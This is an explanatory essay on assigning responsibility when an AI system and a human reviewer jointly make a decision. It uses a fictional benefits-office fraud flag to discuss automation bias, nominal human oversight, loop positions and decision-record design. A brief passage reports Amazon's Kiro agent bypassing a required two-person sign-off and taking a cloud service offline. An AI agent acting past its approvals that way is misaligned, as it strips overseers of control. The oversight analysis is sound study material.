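# Attributing responsibility for decisions made jointly by AI systems and human staff

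## What has to be explained when a reviewed AI decision causes harm

Many organisations let an AI system propose a decision and have an employee, the reviewer, confirm, change or reject it. Banks use this arrangement to screen suspicious transactions, and some employers, lenders and insurers use it to handle applications and claims. A decision is joint when both the system's output and a person's action shape it before it takes effect. When a joint decision causes harm, attributing responsibility means finding out what produced the harm and who has to answer for it. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have all worked on this problem, but they do not all mean the same thing by "responsibility".

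The following fictional case illustrates most of the difficulty of attributing responsibility. A benefits office uses a model to look for fraudulent claims. The model draws on an outdated earnings record and flags an honest claim as fraud. A caseworker opens the case and confirms the flag after 11 seconds. The office has set a target of 60 cases an hour, and confirming a flag takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason. The office suspends the payment, and the claimant goes without money.

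### Four places where the error can lie

The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the benefits office. The error behind the suspension can lie in the model, the reviewer, the interaction between them, or the conditions that the provider or deployer set.

The model is the natural place to begin because its output was wrong, though that output may have been right for the record it received. If the model does not account for the age of its records, the model is defective. But if the office's database supplied an old record with a new date, the model may have worked as its designers intended, and the fault lies in how the office keeps its data.

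Suppose instead that the file contained enough evidence to show that the flag was wrong, and that the caseworker had the time and authority to check it but did not. Then the error lies with the caseworker. The timing gives some support to this explanation. The target of 60 cases an hour allows an average of 60 seconds per case, so the target alone did not force the caseworker to decide this claim in 11 seconds.

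It may have done so indirectly, though, because the 60 seconds are an average over the whole queue. Suppose that looking into a flag and writing out a rejection takes four minutes, three more than the target allows. Each 11-second confirmation saves 49 seconds, so it takes nearly four of them to make up for one rejection. Caseworkers therefore have a reason to confirm flags without looking into them, even if nobody orders them to. More than one organisation may have set these conditions. The office chose the target, but the one-click button may have come with the provider's software. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can survive in name only. It is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is.

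An interaction failure is an error that arises from how the output and the reviewer affect each other. It is harder to see because each half can look acceptable alone. Perhaps the caseworker would have passed this claim after reading the file without a flag, and perhaps the flag was a fair reason for a second look. Together they led to a suspension because the caseworker treated the flag as a finding, and the office then assumed that the caseworker's click meant the claim had been checked. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other evidence against it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a broader cause, arguing that a system can shift a person's attention and confidence, and so shape the judgement, while the person remains responsible for the final decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses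 work by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who warn that policymakers expect a human and a machine together to combine the strengths of both, when such hybrids "can exacerbate the worst of each".

These four faults can occur together. On a single claim, the record can be out of date, the caseworker careless, the flag misleading and the target absurd. An investigator who stops at the first fault may miss the one that caused the harm.

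### "A human approved it" and "the AI recommended it"

Two short explanations are available to the office, and both are true. A human approved the suspension. The AI recommended it.

The approval shows little more than that someone clicked before the suspension. It doesn't show whether the caseworker saw the earnings record or its date, whether they could practically have rejected the suspension at that pace, or whether any other caseworker in the office would have decided differently. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes how a person can keep formal responsibility for a judgement whose substance came largely from an AI system. People also seem too ready to accept such an approval as an explanation. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI system share moral responsibility for a mistake, observers shift it onto the human.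 If the caseworker takes the blame for a system they could hardly control, they are what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The recommendation alone doesn't explain the harm either, because a flag doesn't suspend anything by itself. The office decided what would happen once a flag was confirmed, and it employed someone who could reject the flag.

Agreeing or disagreeing with a machine does not by itself show whether a person acted well. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised dealing. A later inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk and operations systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the Global Equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people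 should always have to resign in such cases, given how many false alarms warning systems produce. Judging UBS for not acting on a correct warning, or the invented caseworker for accepting a wrong one, requires knowing what the people involved could see and do at the time and how reliable the system's warnings had been.

### Role, cause, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" combines several questions. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, causal responsibility, moral responsibility and liability, among others, and the benefits case shows why these distinctions are useful.

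Role responsibility concerns the duties that come with a person's job. If the office's rules say that a caseworker must check the evidence behind every flag, the caseworker has that duty even if the target makes checking them all infeasible. But a caseworker could break this duty without affecting the outcome.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party's action made a difference to the outcome, regardless of how much blame the party deserves. The payment would have continued if the caseworker had rejected the flag. It would also have continued if the earnings record had been current, because the model would not have raised the flag. Both the caseworker and whoever maintained the record therefore have some causal responsibility.

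People are morally responsible for a decision when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it, which usually requires both control and knowledge. For the caseworker, the questions are whether they could have done otherwise and whether they knew, or should have known, that the flag might rest on old data. The same questions apply to the manager who set the target and the people who designed the screen.

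Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or face punishment for it. It depends on the facts, the legal rules and the standard of proof. Douer and Meyer note that criminal law requires causation to be proved to a high standard, often "beyond a reasonable doubt", while civil cases generally require only that the causal claim be more probable than the alternative. The same evidence can therefore be enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction.

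The answers to these questions can easily differ. A caseworker who confirms a *correct* flag in 11 seconds without reading the file has broken a duty and undermined the review process, but has not caused a wrongful suspension. A caseworker who studies the file for ten minutes, finds only the outdated record and confirms a wrong flag has helped to cause the harm, but may deserve no blame. The law may also require the office to repay the claimant even if no individual in it behaved badly. The common mistake is to assume that because the caseworker was the checker, the caseworker let the harm happen and is therefore at fault, when each step in that reasoning needs its own evidence.

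The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who named the responsibility gap in 2004, argued that a machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways its maker could not predict and its operator cannot control. We hold people morally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, so there may be harms for which no one is responsible. Douer and Meyer use the term more modestly, for the difficulty of assessing how much responsibility a human had. The benefits case probably fits their usage, since somebody could surely have foreseen that earnings records go out of date.

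The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Several people may each have had some control and some knowledge, but too little for any one of them to look like the culprit. In the benefits office, they would include the person who maintains the earnings data, the designer of the screen, the manager who set the target and the caseworker.

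*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends dividing oversight among several roles: an operator monitors single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers analyse the system over time, and a compliance officer watches how operators and developers communicate. This may well catch more errors, but it also involves more people, which worsens Thompson's problem of many hands. Good records can reduce that problem by showing who did what, but they cannot supply the foresight that is missing in the cases Matthias describes.

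### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on AI oversight classifies systems by a person's role in the decision. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors and can intervene in a system that acts by itself. When people are out of the loop, nobody reviews the system's action or can stop it from taking effect. Some work, including *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), adds a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

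The caseworker in the invented example is in the loop. If the office let the model suspend payments directly, and the caseworker monitored a list of suspensions and could reverse them, the caseworker would be on the loop. If the model suspended payments whenever a score exceeded a threshold, and no one reviewed the suspensions, all staff would be out of the loop.

Authors differ on where being "in" the loop ends and being "on" it begins. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, as quoted in *The Law of Stop*, count a human as "in" the loop if she "has the ability to intervene in an individual decision", which would include many people whom others place on the loop. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which classify publicly reported AI failures, describe the human in the loop as someone who "actively chooses" to proceed with the system's suggestion. An investigator of the benefits case would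 want to know whether one click after 11 seconds is an active choice. The label describes a person's place in the process but not the quality of their review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control the strongest form, but adds that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high.

### What incident records show about human review

It would help to know how often harmful AI decisions had a person in this position. The most careful rules for coding incidents come from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), a study of corporate disclosure. The study gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with the financial filings of the companies involved. For each incident, a language model used a written codebook to identify the system's act through which the harm occurred, and then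 to classify who stood between that act and the people harmed.

The codebook has five labels: the three loop positions, "human support" for a person's own acts that used the system as a tool, and "unknown". An organisation counts as in the loop only if a person reviewed each case, so an automatic suspension that applies to every output is out of the loop. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. Every label needs support from a verbatim passage in the incident record or the linked articles, not from general knowledge about how such offices work. If no passage supports a label, the answer is "unknown".

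Allmendinger and colleagues don't report what share of incidents had a reviewer or what share were labelled unknown. The label was a by-product of a study about disclosure, and the individual codes are in the dataset they released. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because all 1,901 incidents involve a company that files with the US securities regulator. A public benefits office would appear only if such a company had supplied its model. Which incidents enter the databases also depends heavily on news coverage.

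The same codebook shows how classification can hide an interaction failure. Coders assign each incident to the single layer where the harm first arose, and they put a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned under the system's capability. They would classify the benefits case that way, and the label would not include the 11 seconds, the target or the written reason.

A second study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for a related question. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents involving AI agents, systems that take actions towards a user's goals. The user was involved at each contribution the agent made in 453 incidents (65%), and the agent took the lead in the other 242. The user in these incidents is often the person harmed, such as someone misled by a chatbot, whom Allmendinger and colleagues would not count as a human in the loop,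 so the 65% is not the share of failures that a reviewer missed. Wang and colleagues also found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements consistently enough to code them, and they caution that their counts describe reported incidents, not how often failures happen in use.

Individual cases are more instructive than totals about whether a required human review took place. Amazon required two people to sign off changes to its live systems. Its Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's access rights, made a change without that sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. Public reports seldom contain enough detail to establish whether a review was bypassed, so the organisation's own records are the main evidence.

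### The order of work

An investigation of the benefits case would therefore start with what the caseworker could see, how long they had, and whether they could reject a flag without penalty. It would then use the records the office should have kept at the time of the decision, and those the law obliged it to keep, to reconstruct the sequence from the earnings record to the suspended payment. The investigator also needs to examine many cases, because one claim cannot show whether caseworkers routinely confirm wrong flags. All of this evidence is needed to test whether a current record, a slower review or a different screen would have prevented the suspension. After that test, the investigator would judge whether the caseworker's decision was reasonable given what they could know in those 11 seconds, and then consider blame and liability.

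## Finding out what the human reviewer was able to decide

The rules of the invented benefits office may give the caseworker the final say on every flag, but the caseworker may still have no workable way to reject a suspension. An inquiry should therefore find out which choices the caseworker really had before it judges the one they made.

### Could the reviewer's answer change the result?

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) take a test of what a reviewer was able to decide from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve. They treat the AI system and the procedure around it as a machine that sometimes pauses, asks a person a question and continues with the answer. They assume only that the designer cannot know the answer in advance, not that the person will answer correctly or even consistently.

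A question is a "real query" if different answers send the machine down paths that do not all have the same set of possible results. Stopping the process does not count as a result. The number of real queries distinguishes three arrangements. "Trivial monitoring" has none, so the person can only let the process finish or stop it. Chiodo and colleagues place the driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 in this category. An "endpoint action" has exactly one, and the person's answer to it is the final result. An "involved interaction" has several, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

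One example is a route planner. If it shows the driver a single route to take or ignore, the driver is only monitoring. If it offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient route and a few others, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. In the involved version, the driver types that they want to visit their sibling, and the planner asks when they are travelling, what they need to bring and who is coming along. Each question depends on the previous answer. The planner may end by suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

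The number of questions on a screen does not show which arrangement is in use. A planner that seems highly interactive because it asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions could in principle list all 2<sup>20</sup> combinations of answers, about a million, and ask for one choice at the end. A question can also matter only in combination with another. Suppose a machine has to predict the sum of two unknown whole numbers. Being told that the first number is even rules out no sums by itself, but being told that the second is even as well shows that the sum is even.

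The benefits case is hard to classify because it depends on what the caseworker could do with a flag. If they could only reject it and stop the process, the arrangement is trivial monitoring. If they could also choose a smaller reduction in the payment, it would be an endpoint action. Either way, stopping the process would have been enough to protect the claimant. The classification measures how much a person contributes to a decision, not whether they could have prevented a particular harm. In an office where the model refuses new applications, the power to stop the process would help claimants much less, because blocking a refusal doesn't start a payment.

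For an inquiry into harm, the test should therefore change slightly, to whether any answer open to the caseworker would have led to a different outcome for the claimant. Suppose the invented office suspends payments while a supervisor reviews each rejected flag. Both buttons would then lead to at least a temporary suspension. An investigator would discover this only by following a rejected case through the system. Chiodo and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which a system prompts a person for a judgement and then ignores the answer or does the opposite.

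Reviewers can also stop exercising a choice out of habit. The German credit agency SCHUFA supplied scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice found in 2023 that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that SCHUFA was in effect making an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as a slide from an endpoint action back to trivial monitoring. A bank that accepts every applicant above a threshold and declines everyone below it is only applying a rule that software could apply.

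Reviewers can reject only the outputs that are sent to them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers by topic. A rule sending every output that scored below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another, although the configurations were about equally accurate (68.2% to 70.3%). Some of this spread probably comes from how the experiment extracted the scores, because in some configurations the score could come from a point before the model's final answer. An office could easily make the same technical choice without noticing that it also determines how many outputs its staff see.

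### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer who can change the outcome still needs to know when something is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what they can do about it. They also need self-control, which is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Finally, their intentions must fit the role, so that they want to reduce the risk. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

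For the invented benefits office, the conditions translate into questions like these:

| Condition | Questions for the investigator | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | What could the caseworker do with a flag, and what happened to the payment after each choice? Could they correct the earnings record? | Account permissions; a rejected case followed from start to finish |
| Understanding | Did the screen show the record's date? Had the caseworker ever seen a wrong flag in training? | The screen as it stood that day; training material; interviews |
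| Self-control | How long had the caseworker been working? Could they set a case aside and return to it? | Rotas; queue logs; interviews |
| Fitting intentions | What did managers measure and reward? Did the caseworker have another duty that pulled the other way? | Targets; appraisals; managers' messages; interviews |

Self-control depends partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of such jobs and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

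On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An office therefore contradicts itself if it denies its caseworkers the means to check a flag and then blames them for not checking it. People seem to sense some of this themselves. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash.

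Read strictly, the knowledge condition also excuses a caseworker who could have opened the file but didn't, because they didn't know what it contained. The investigator should therefore establish separately what the screen displayed, what the caseworker could have opened and what they did open.

In discussing the reviewer's power, Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, from options that are real but unattractive. A stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option, and so is any action that the organisation ignores by default.

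The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a very similar case in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). In October 2024 the Home Office, the interior ministry, introduced a border records system called Helios. Helios is not an AI model, but it had the same problem of wrong records as the benefits case, and these could lead officers to wrongly detain travellers for extra checks. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had no dedicated way to report errors to the owners of the data. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong.

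In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. Those requests alone could mislead an investigator into thinking that staff had a working way to fix errors. Staff could evidently spot errors once they had somewhere to report them, because after the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system, they had raised more than 6,500 incidents by March 2026, and around 5,000 incorrect records were gone.

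### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The caseworker in the invented office could reject the flag, but doing so was unattractive because only a rejection required a written reason. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify their decisions can make reviewers more attentive but can also backfire. Reviewers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand if they doubt they could explain overriding it.

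Thin evidence suggests the same imbalance in real public bodies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool listed in an algorithm register, where organisations describe the systems they use. According to the register, caseworkers have the final say. One participant in the study objected that the register cannot show the conditions caseworkers work under. They may be short of time, and if they depart from Avola's recommendation, they may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. If that is right, a caseworker who correctly disagrees with Avola could face more scrutiny than one who wrongly agrees. But this is one participant's comment, and the researchers did not measure how caseworkers behaved.

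Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), uses fixed rules to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that staff can accept or reject each recommendation, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for either. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in another system to start it. The ICO accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations, but it was ruling on which documents the Home Office had to release and did not study how staff used the tool in practice, which can differ greatly from the formal description.

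The campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025 that IPIC's "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The complaint could be right even if the Home Office's description is accurate in every detail. Someone with access to the tool could settle much of this by counting the steps and written fields required to accept a recommendation and to reject one. Outsiders cannot easily do that, and Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still describes IPIC as opaque.

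An obvious remedy is to make agreeing and overriding equally burdensome for the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and making sure that overriding does not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly want reviewers to justify decisions in their own words. This would help, but probably less than it seems. Suppose the four minutes a rejection takes in the invented office consist of two and a half minutes looking into the flag and one and a half writing the reason. Requiring a reason for confirmations too would remove the difference in writing time, but a caseworker who confirms without looking would still save two and a half minutes, and could paste in the same sentence every time. Unless the target also changes, caseworkers may write more without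 checking the flags any more than before.

Researchers sometimes infer how much power reviewers have from how often they reject a system's recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, uses this rate to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. The rate is a sensible starting point because it reflects what reviewers do rather than what their job descriptions say, but it means little without an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If 98% of recommendations are correct, a perfect reviewer rejects only 2% of them. If 70% are correct, reviewers who reject 2% are accepting most of the wrong ones. Even with an estimate of the system's errors, the rate doesn't show whether reviewers were unable to reject recommendations or chose not to.

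### Five kinds of failure

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human review into five categories: the machine, the process and workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances. The list comes mainly from ethics consultations that one of them gave to more than 25 AI start-ups. People there understood technical faults well, but repeatedly attributed other problems to "human error", which they regarded as not their responsibility. Most of the categories are meant to separate the different problems grouped under that label.

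All five could apply to the invented benefits case. The machine produced a wrong flag from an outdated record. The workflow required 60 cases an hour. The interface made confirming easier than rejecting, and may have shown the flag without the date of the record behind it. The caseworker may have been tired, too trusting or afraid to stand out by rejecting flags. Outside the office, there may have been political pressure to reduce fraud, or a law requiring suspension on mere suspicion.

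The fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019 shows how such faults can combine to leave someone in charge in name only. As Chiodo and colleagues recount it, the alarm system displayed the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, unsupervised on his third day, sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. To avoid false callouts, fire alarms in France do not notify the fire brigade automatically, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone phoned. The employee could have phoned at once, but he had neither the information nor the training to know that he should.

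The categories are more useful as a checklist than for dividing responsibility, because they overlap and do not correspond to organisations. Chiodo and colleagues' categories could place the hourly target under workflow, as an unrealistic expectation, or under outside circumstances, as an inappropriate workplace requirement. The confirm button is part of the interface, but the provider may have designed it while the office decided that rejections needed a written reason.

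### Does more involvement make responsibility harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues would like the law to push organisations towards involved interaction. Each real query requires the machine to present something to a person in terms they can understand, which breaks one opaque computation into several smaller ones and makes the decision easier to explain. But the researchers argue that involved interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. When a person acts once, at the end, their contribution is fairly clear. In a long exchange, each answer changes what the machine does next, and each question changes how the person sees the case. The researchers call this trade-off unavoidable and doubt that even a full log of the exchange would remove it.

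Suppose the invented office replaces its flags with an assistant that questions the caseworker. When it asks whether the claimant has changed employer, the caseworker checks the outdated record and answers no. When it asks whether the claimant has explained a gap in their reported income, the caseworker, by now suspicious, answers no again, and the assistant recommends suspension. The log would show exactly where the outdated record entered the decision, which a flag alone would not.

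If the office has logged the inputs, the settings and the exact version of the model, an investigator can rerun the exchange with the first answer changed to yes. If the assistant still recommends suspension, that answer probably made no difference. One rerun may not be enough, because a model's output can vary even when nothing has changed. When Yorke ran one configuration five times with identical settings, 5.42% of the questions received a different label at least once. Repeated runs can show how often each result occurs.

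The problem is harder when the changed answer leads the assistant to ask a question the caseworker never saw, because the log contains no reply to it. The investigator can ask the caseworker now, but the caseworker knows how the case ended. Giving the same exchange to other caseworkers shows how people in that job tend to answer, which is useful evidence about the arrangement but doesn't establish what this caseworker would have said. Reruns of longer exchanges are likely to reach such a point more often. Good records therefore weaken the trade-off considerably for the machine but much less for the human.

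The other half of the claim, that responsibility is clearer when the person acts only once, seems overstated. A single click shows who acted last but not whose judgement the decision expressed, as the court recognised when it looked beyond the banks to SCHUFA's scores. The original benefits case involves only one click, and it is already hard to separate that click from the outdated record as a cause of the harm. Chiodo and colleagues argue from the structure of these arrangements and do not compare actual investigations of short and long exchanges. A long exchange with good records might well be easier to investigate than an 11-second confirmation with none, particularly if the caseworker noted the reason for each answer at the time, since a rerun cannot recover those reasons.

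## What to record at the time of the decision

Some evidence about a joint decision disappears quickly. In the invented benefits office, the caseworker closes the screen, a colleague updates the earnings record, and the provider installs a new version of the model. An investigator who arrives three weeks later can still see that the payment was suspended, but may not be able to recover the data the model received or the page the caseworker looked at. The office therefore has to design its decision record, the stored account of one decision, before it knows which decisions will go wrong.

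### Why an audit trail is not enough

Most business software keeps an audit trail, which lists who did what and when. The trade publication TechTarget contrasts this with a "decision trail", which also covers the evidence available, how the AI system interpreted it, what the reviewer saw and what they accepted or questioned. An audit trail records the final step of a decision well, but AI systems often influence earlier steps by selecting and summarising what a person sees.

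In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the whole chain behind a decision: where each input came from, who processed it and how, what staff did, and what followed. They compare this to tracing a product through its supply chain. They worry mainly that data becomes hard to follow once it passes between programs or organisations, so a faulty sensor can cause disruption far away without anyone seeing the connection. The claimant's earnings might likewise have passed from an employer to a tax authority and then to the office's database before the model used them. An audit trail that starts when the caseworker logs in would not record those transfers.

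An application can capture this provenance automatically by reporting the events its designers chose in advance, which keeps the record short but leaves out whatever they didn't foresee. The operating system can instead log every flow of data, which misses less but can produce an enormous volume of records. Neither method captures what an employee was thinking, so somebody has to ask, preferably before the employee knows how the case turned out.

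*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) focuses on the organisation rather than the data. It borrows from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. A process is "reviewable" if its records allow this kind of examination at every stage, from commissioning the system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them. For a single decision, the paper calls for records of the model's inputs and outputs, how the system presented them to staff, and what actually happened, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure. The hourly target would belong in the office's deployment records, and the decision record would only need to cite the version in force that day.

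They also warn against recording everything, because too many logs can bury the relevant entry and expose more private information. Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their readers. But an incomplete record can mislead investigators about where the problem lies. If the office logs every click by its caseworkers but nothing about its data, investigators will tend to blame a caseworker even when the data was at fault.

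### The benefits case in W3C PROV

PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a decision. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

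PROV diagrams show entities as ovals and activities as rectangles. The arrows point from the future to the past, as Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain, so a reader can start from the harm and work backwards. For the invented benefits case, the arrows would be:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Payment suspension (entity) | was generated by | Review (activity) |
| Review (activity) | was associated with | Caseworker (agent) |
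| Caseworker (agent) | acted on behalf of | Benefits office (agent) |
| Review (activity) | used | Flag (entity) |
| Flag (entity) | was generated by | Scoring (activity) |
| Scoring (activity) | was associated with | Fraud model (agent) |
| Scoring (activity) | used | Earnings record (entity) |

The diagram can also include the office's review rules as a "plan" that the caseworker was supposed to follow, so that an investigator can compare the rules with what happened. The diagram doesn't settle who deserves blame, because PROV's "some form of responsibility" is much looser than moral responsibility. The fraud model counts as an agent because it did the scoring.

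PROV distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a caseworker can have both a flag and a payslip on the screen but base their judgement on only one. A log can show that both were on the screen, but not which one the caseworker relied on. PROV lets whoever writes the record decide when one thing derives from another.

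The order of events can sometimes rule out the AI system's influence on a judgement, though. In PROV, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. If the caseworker records a judgement before the flag appears, that judgement cannot derive from the flag. This is the main reason to record an unaided judgement, which is what a reviewer decides from the file before seeing the AI system's output.

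The basic PROV vocabulary needs additions for joint decisions. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to the interactions of AI agents and mentions an earlier extension, PROV-DfA, for human actions. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, objects that PROV does not record human overrides or indicators of decision quality, and proposes a separate format that records both.

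### What each field is for

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) works out what a decision record needs by leaving out one item at a time and asking what a reader could no longer do. The same test works for the benefits record.

The input snapshot is a copy of the data the model received, with its source and date. Without it, nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or from the data. A link to the live database is not enough, because someone may correct the entry the next day. Solozobov recommends storing personal data as a hash, a short code computed from the data. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy matches the original, but cannot read the earnings record from it, so the office must also keep a copy somewhere secure.

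Recording the model version, and the prompt version if the system is a language model, makes it possible to rerun the case. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends also keeping the settings, the confidence estimate and the rule that turned the output into an action. In the benefits office, that rule is a threshold set by the office, which counts any score above 0.80 as suspected fraud. The provider's model might give a claim a score of 0.83. Recording the score and the threshold separately distinguishes the provider's contribution from the office's.

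The caseworker does not see everything the model receives, so the record also needs a copy of the screen they saw. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical AI agents, stores the context the agent had when it made a decision, and the human's context should be stored for the same reason. The saved screen is some of the best evidence of an interaction failure because it shows how strongly the flag was worded and whether the date of the earnings record was visible.

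A list of the evidence the caseworker opened, and of what else was available, helps reviewers judge whether they acted reasonably. Recording the caseworker's own judgement before they see the AI system's flag helps establish whether the flag changed their mind.

Solozobov's format has a field for the time between the system's output and the human's action, but the office also needs to record when the caseworker opened the case, so that it can tell how long they spent on it. If the model raised a flag at 10:15 and the caseworker confirmed it at 10:42, the field would contain 27 minutes, even if the flag was in a queue for nearly all of that time.

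The action field should distinguish between confirming, changing, rejecting and escalating, and record what happened to the payment as a result. The reason field records the caseworker's explanation before they know the outcome. The authority field records the rules and permissions they acted under, and therefore how much control they had. Without it, an investigator might wrongly assume the caseworker could have corrected the earnings record.

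Confirming a wrong flag and confirming a correct one can leave identical records on the day. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) separates machine errors that reviewers corrected, machine errors they accepted, correct outputs they needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases they escalated. The office can sort its decisions this way only if it goes back and adds what it later learned to the records.

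### A complete record and a poor one

Both records below describe the same invented suspension.

| Field | Complete record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Earnings record showing a full-time job, last updated 14 months earlier; copy stored | – |
| Model and prompt version | Fraud model 3.2, settings file 18; no prompt, because it is not a language model | – |
| Output and score | "Suspected fraud", score 0.83, office threshold 0.80; flag raised at 10:15:02 | – |
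| Screen as shown | Saved image: red warning, earnings figure without its date, one-click confirm button | – |
| Evidence opened | None; claimant's latest payslip available but not opened | – |
| Unaided judgement | None; flag already visible when the case opened | – |
| Time spent | Opened 10:42:07, confirmed 10:42:18; 43rd case since 10:00 | – |
| Action | Confirmed flag; system suspended payment at 10:42:19 | Approved |
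| Reason | None given; screen requires one only for rejections | – |
| Authority | User 214, caseworker; may confirm or reject flags, may not amend earnings records; review rules version 7, target 60 cases an hour | User 214 |
| Later correction | Linked entry 19 days later: earnings record out of date, flag wrong, payment restored | – |

The record "approved by user 214" is accurate but poor. It lists one person and no other possible cause, which encourages the reader to blame that person.

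The complete record includes several things that did not happen, because a blank reason field could mean that the caseworker gave no reason, that the screen never asked for one, or that the software failed to save it. The investigator can use the record to test whether the caseworker would have rejected the flag after opening the payslip, and whether they would have noticed the date if the screen had shown it, but the record does not prove either.

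### Recording a judgement before the flag appears

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI system's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. The paper presents a design rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much reviewers improve or how much longer they take.

The record can help an investigator tell whether a wrong flag got through because the claim would have misled anyone or because the flag misled the caseworker. Writing about software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Ghanem's formula for how often an error gets past a check multiplies the average error rate by the checker's average miss rate, then adds a covariance, which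 is positive when errors and misses tend to occur on the same cases.

Suppose the invented office's model wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, and caseworkers judging unaided would wrongly suspect 10% of them. If these mistakes were unrelated, the model and the caseworkers would both be wrong on 0.5% of honest claims. If the unaided judgements show that both are wrong on 2%, the other 1.5 percentage points are the covariance, and some claims are probably hard for both people and the model. If caseworkers who see the flag go on to confirm wrong flags on 4% of honest claims, something about the normal review is adding another 2 points. Possible causes include the flag's influence and hurried reading. If the office recorded only the final clicks, it would see only the 4%.

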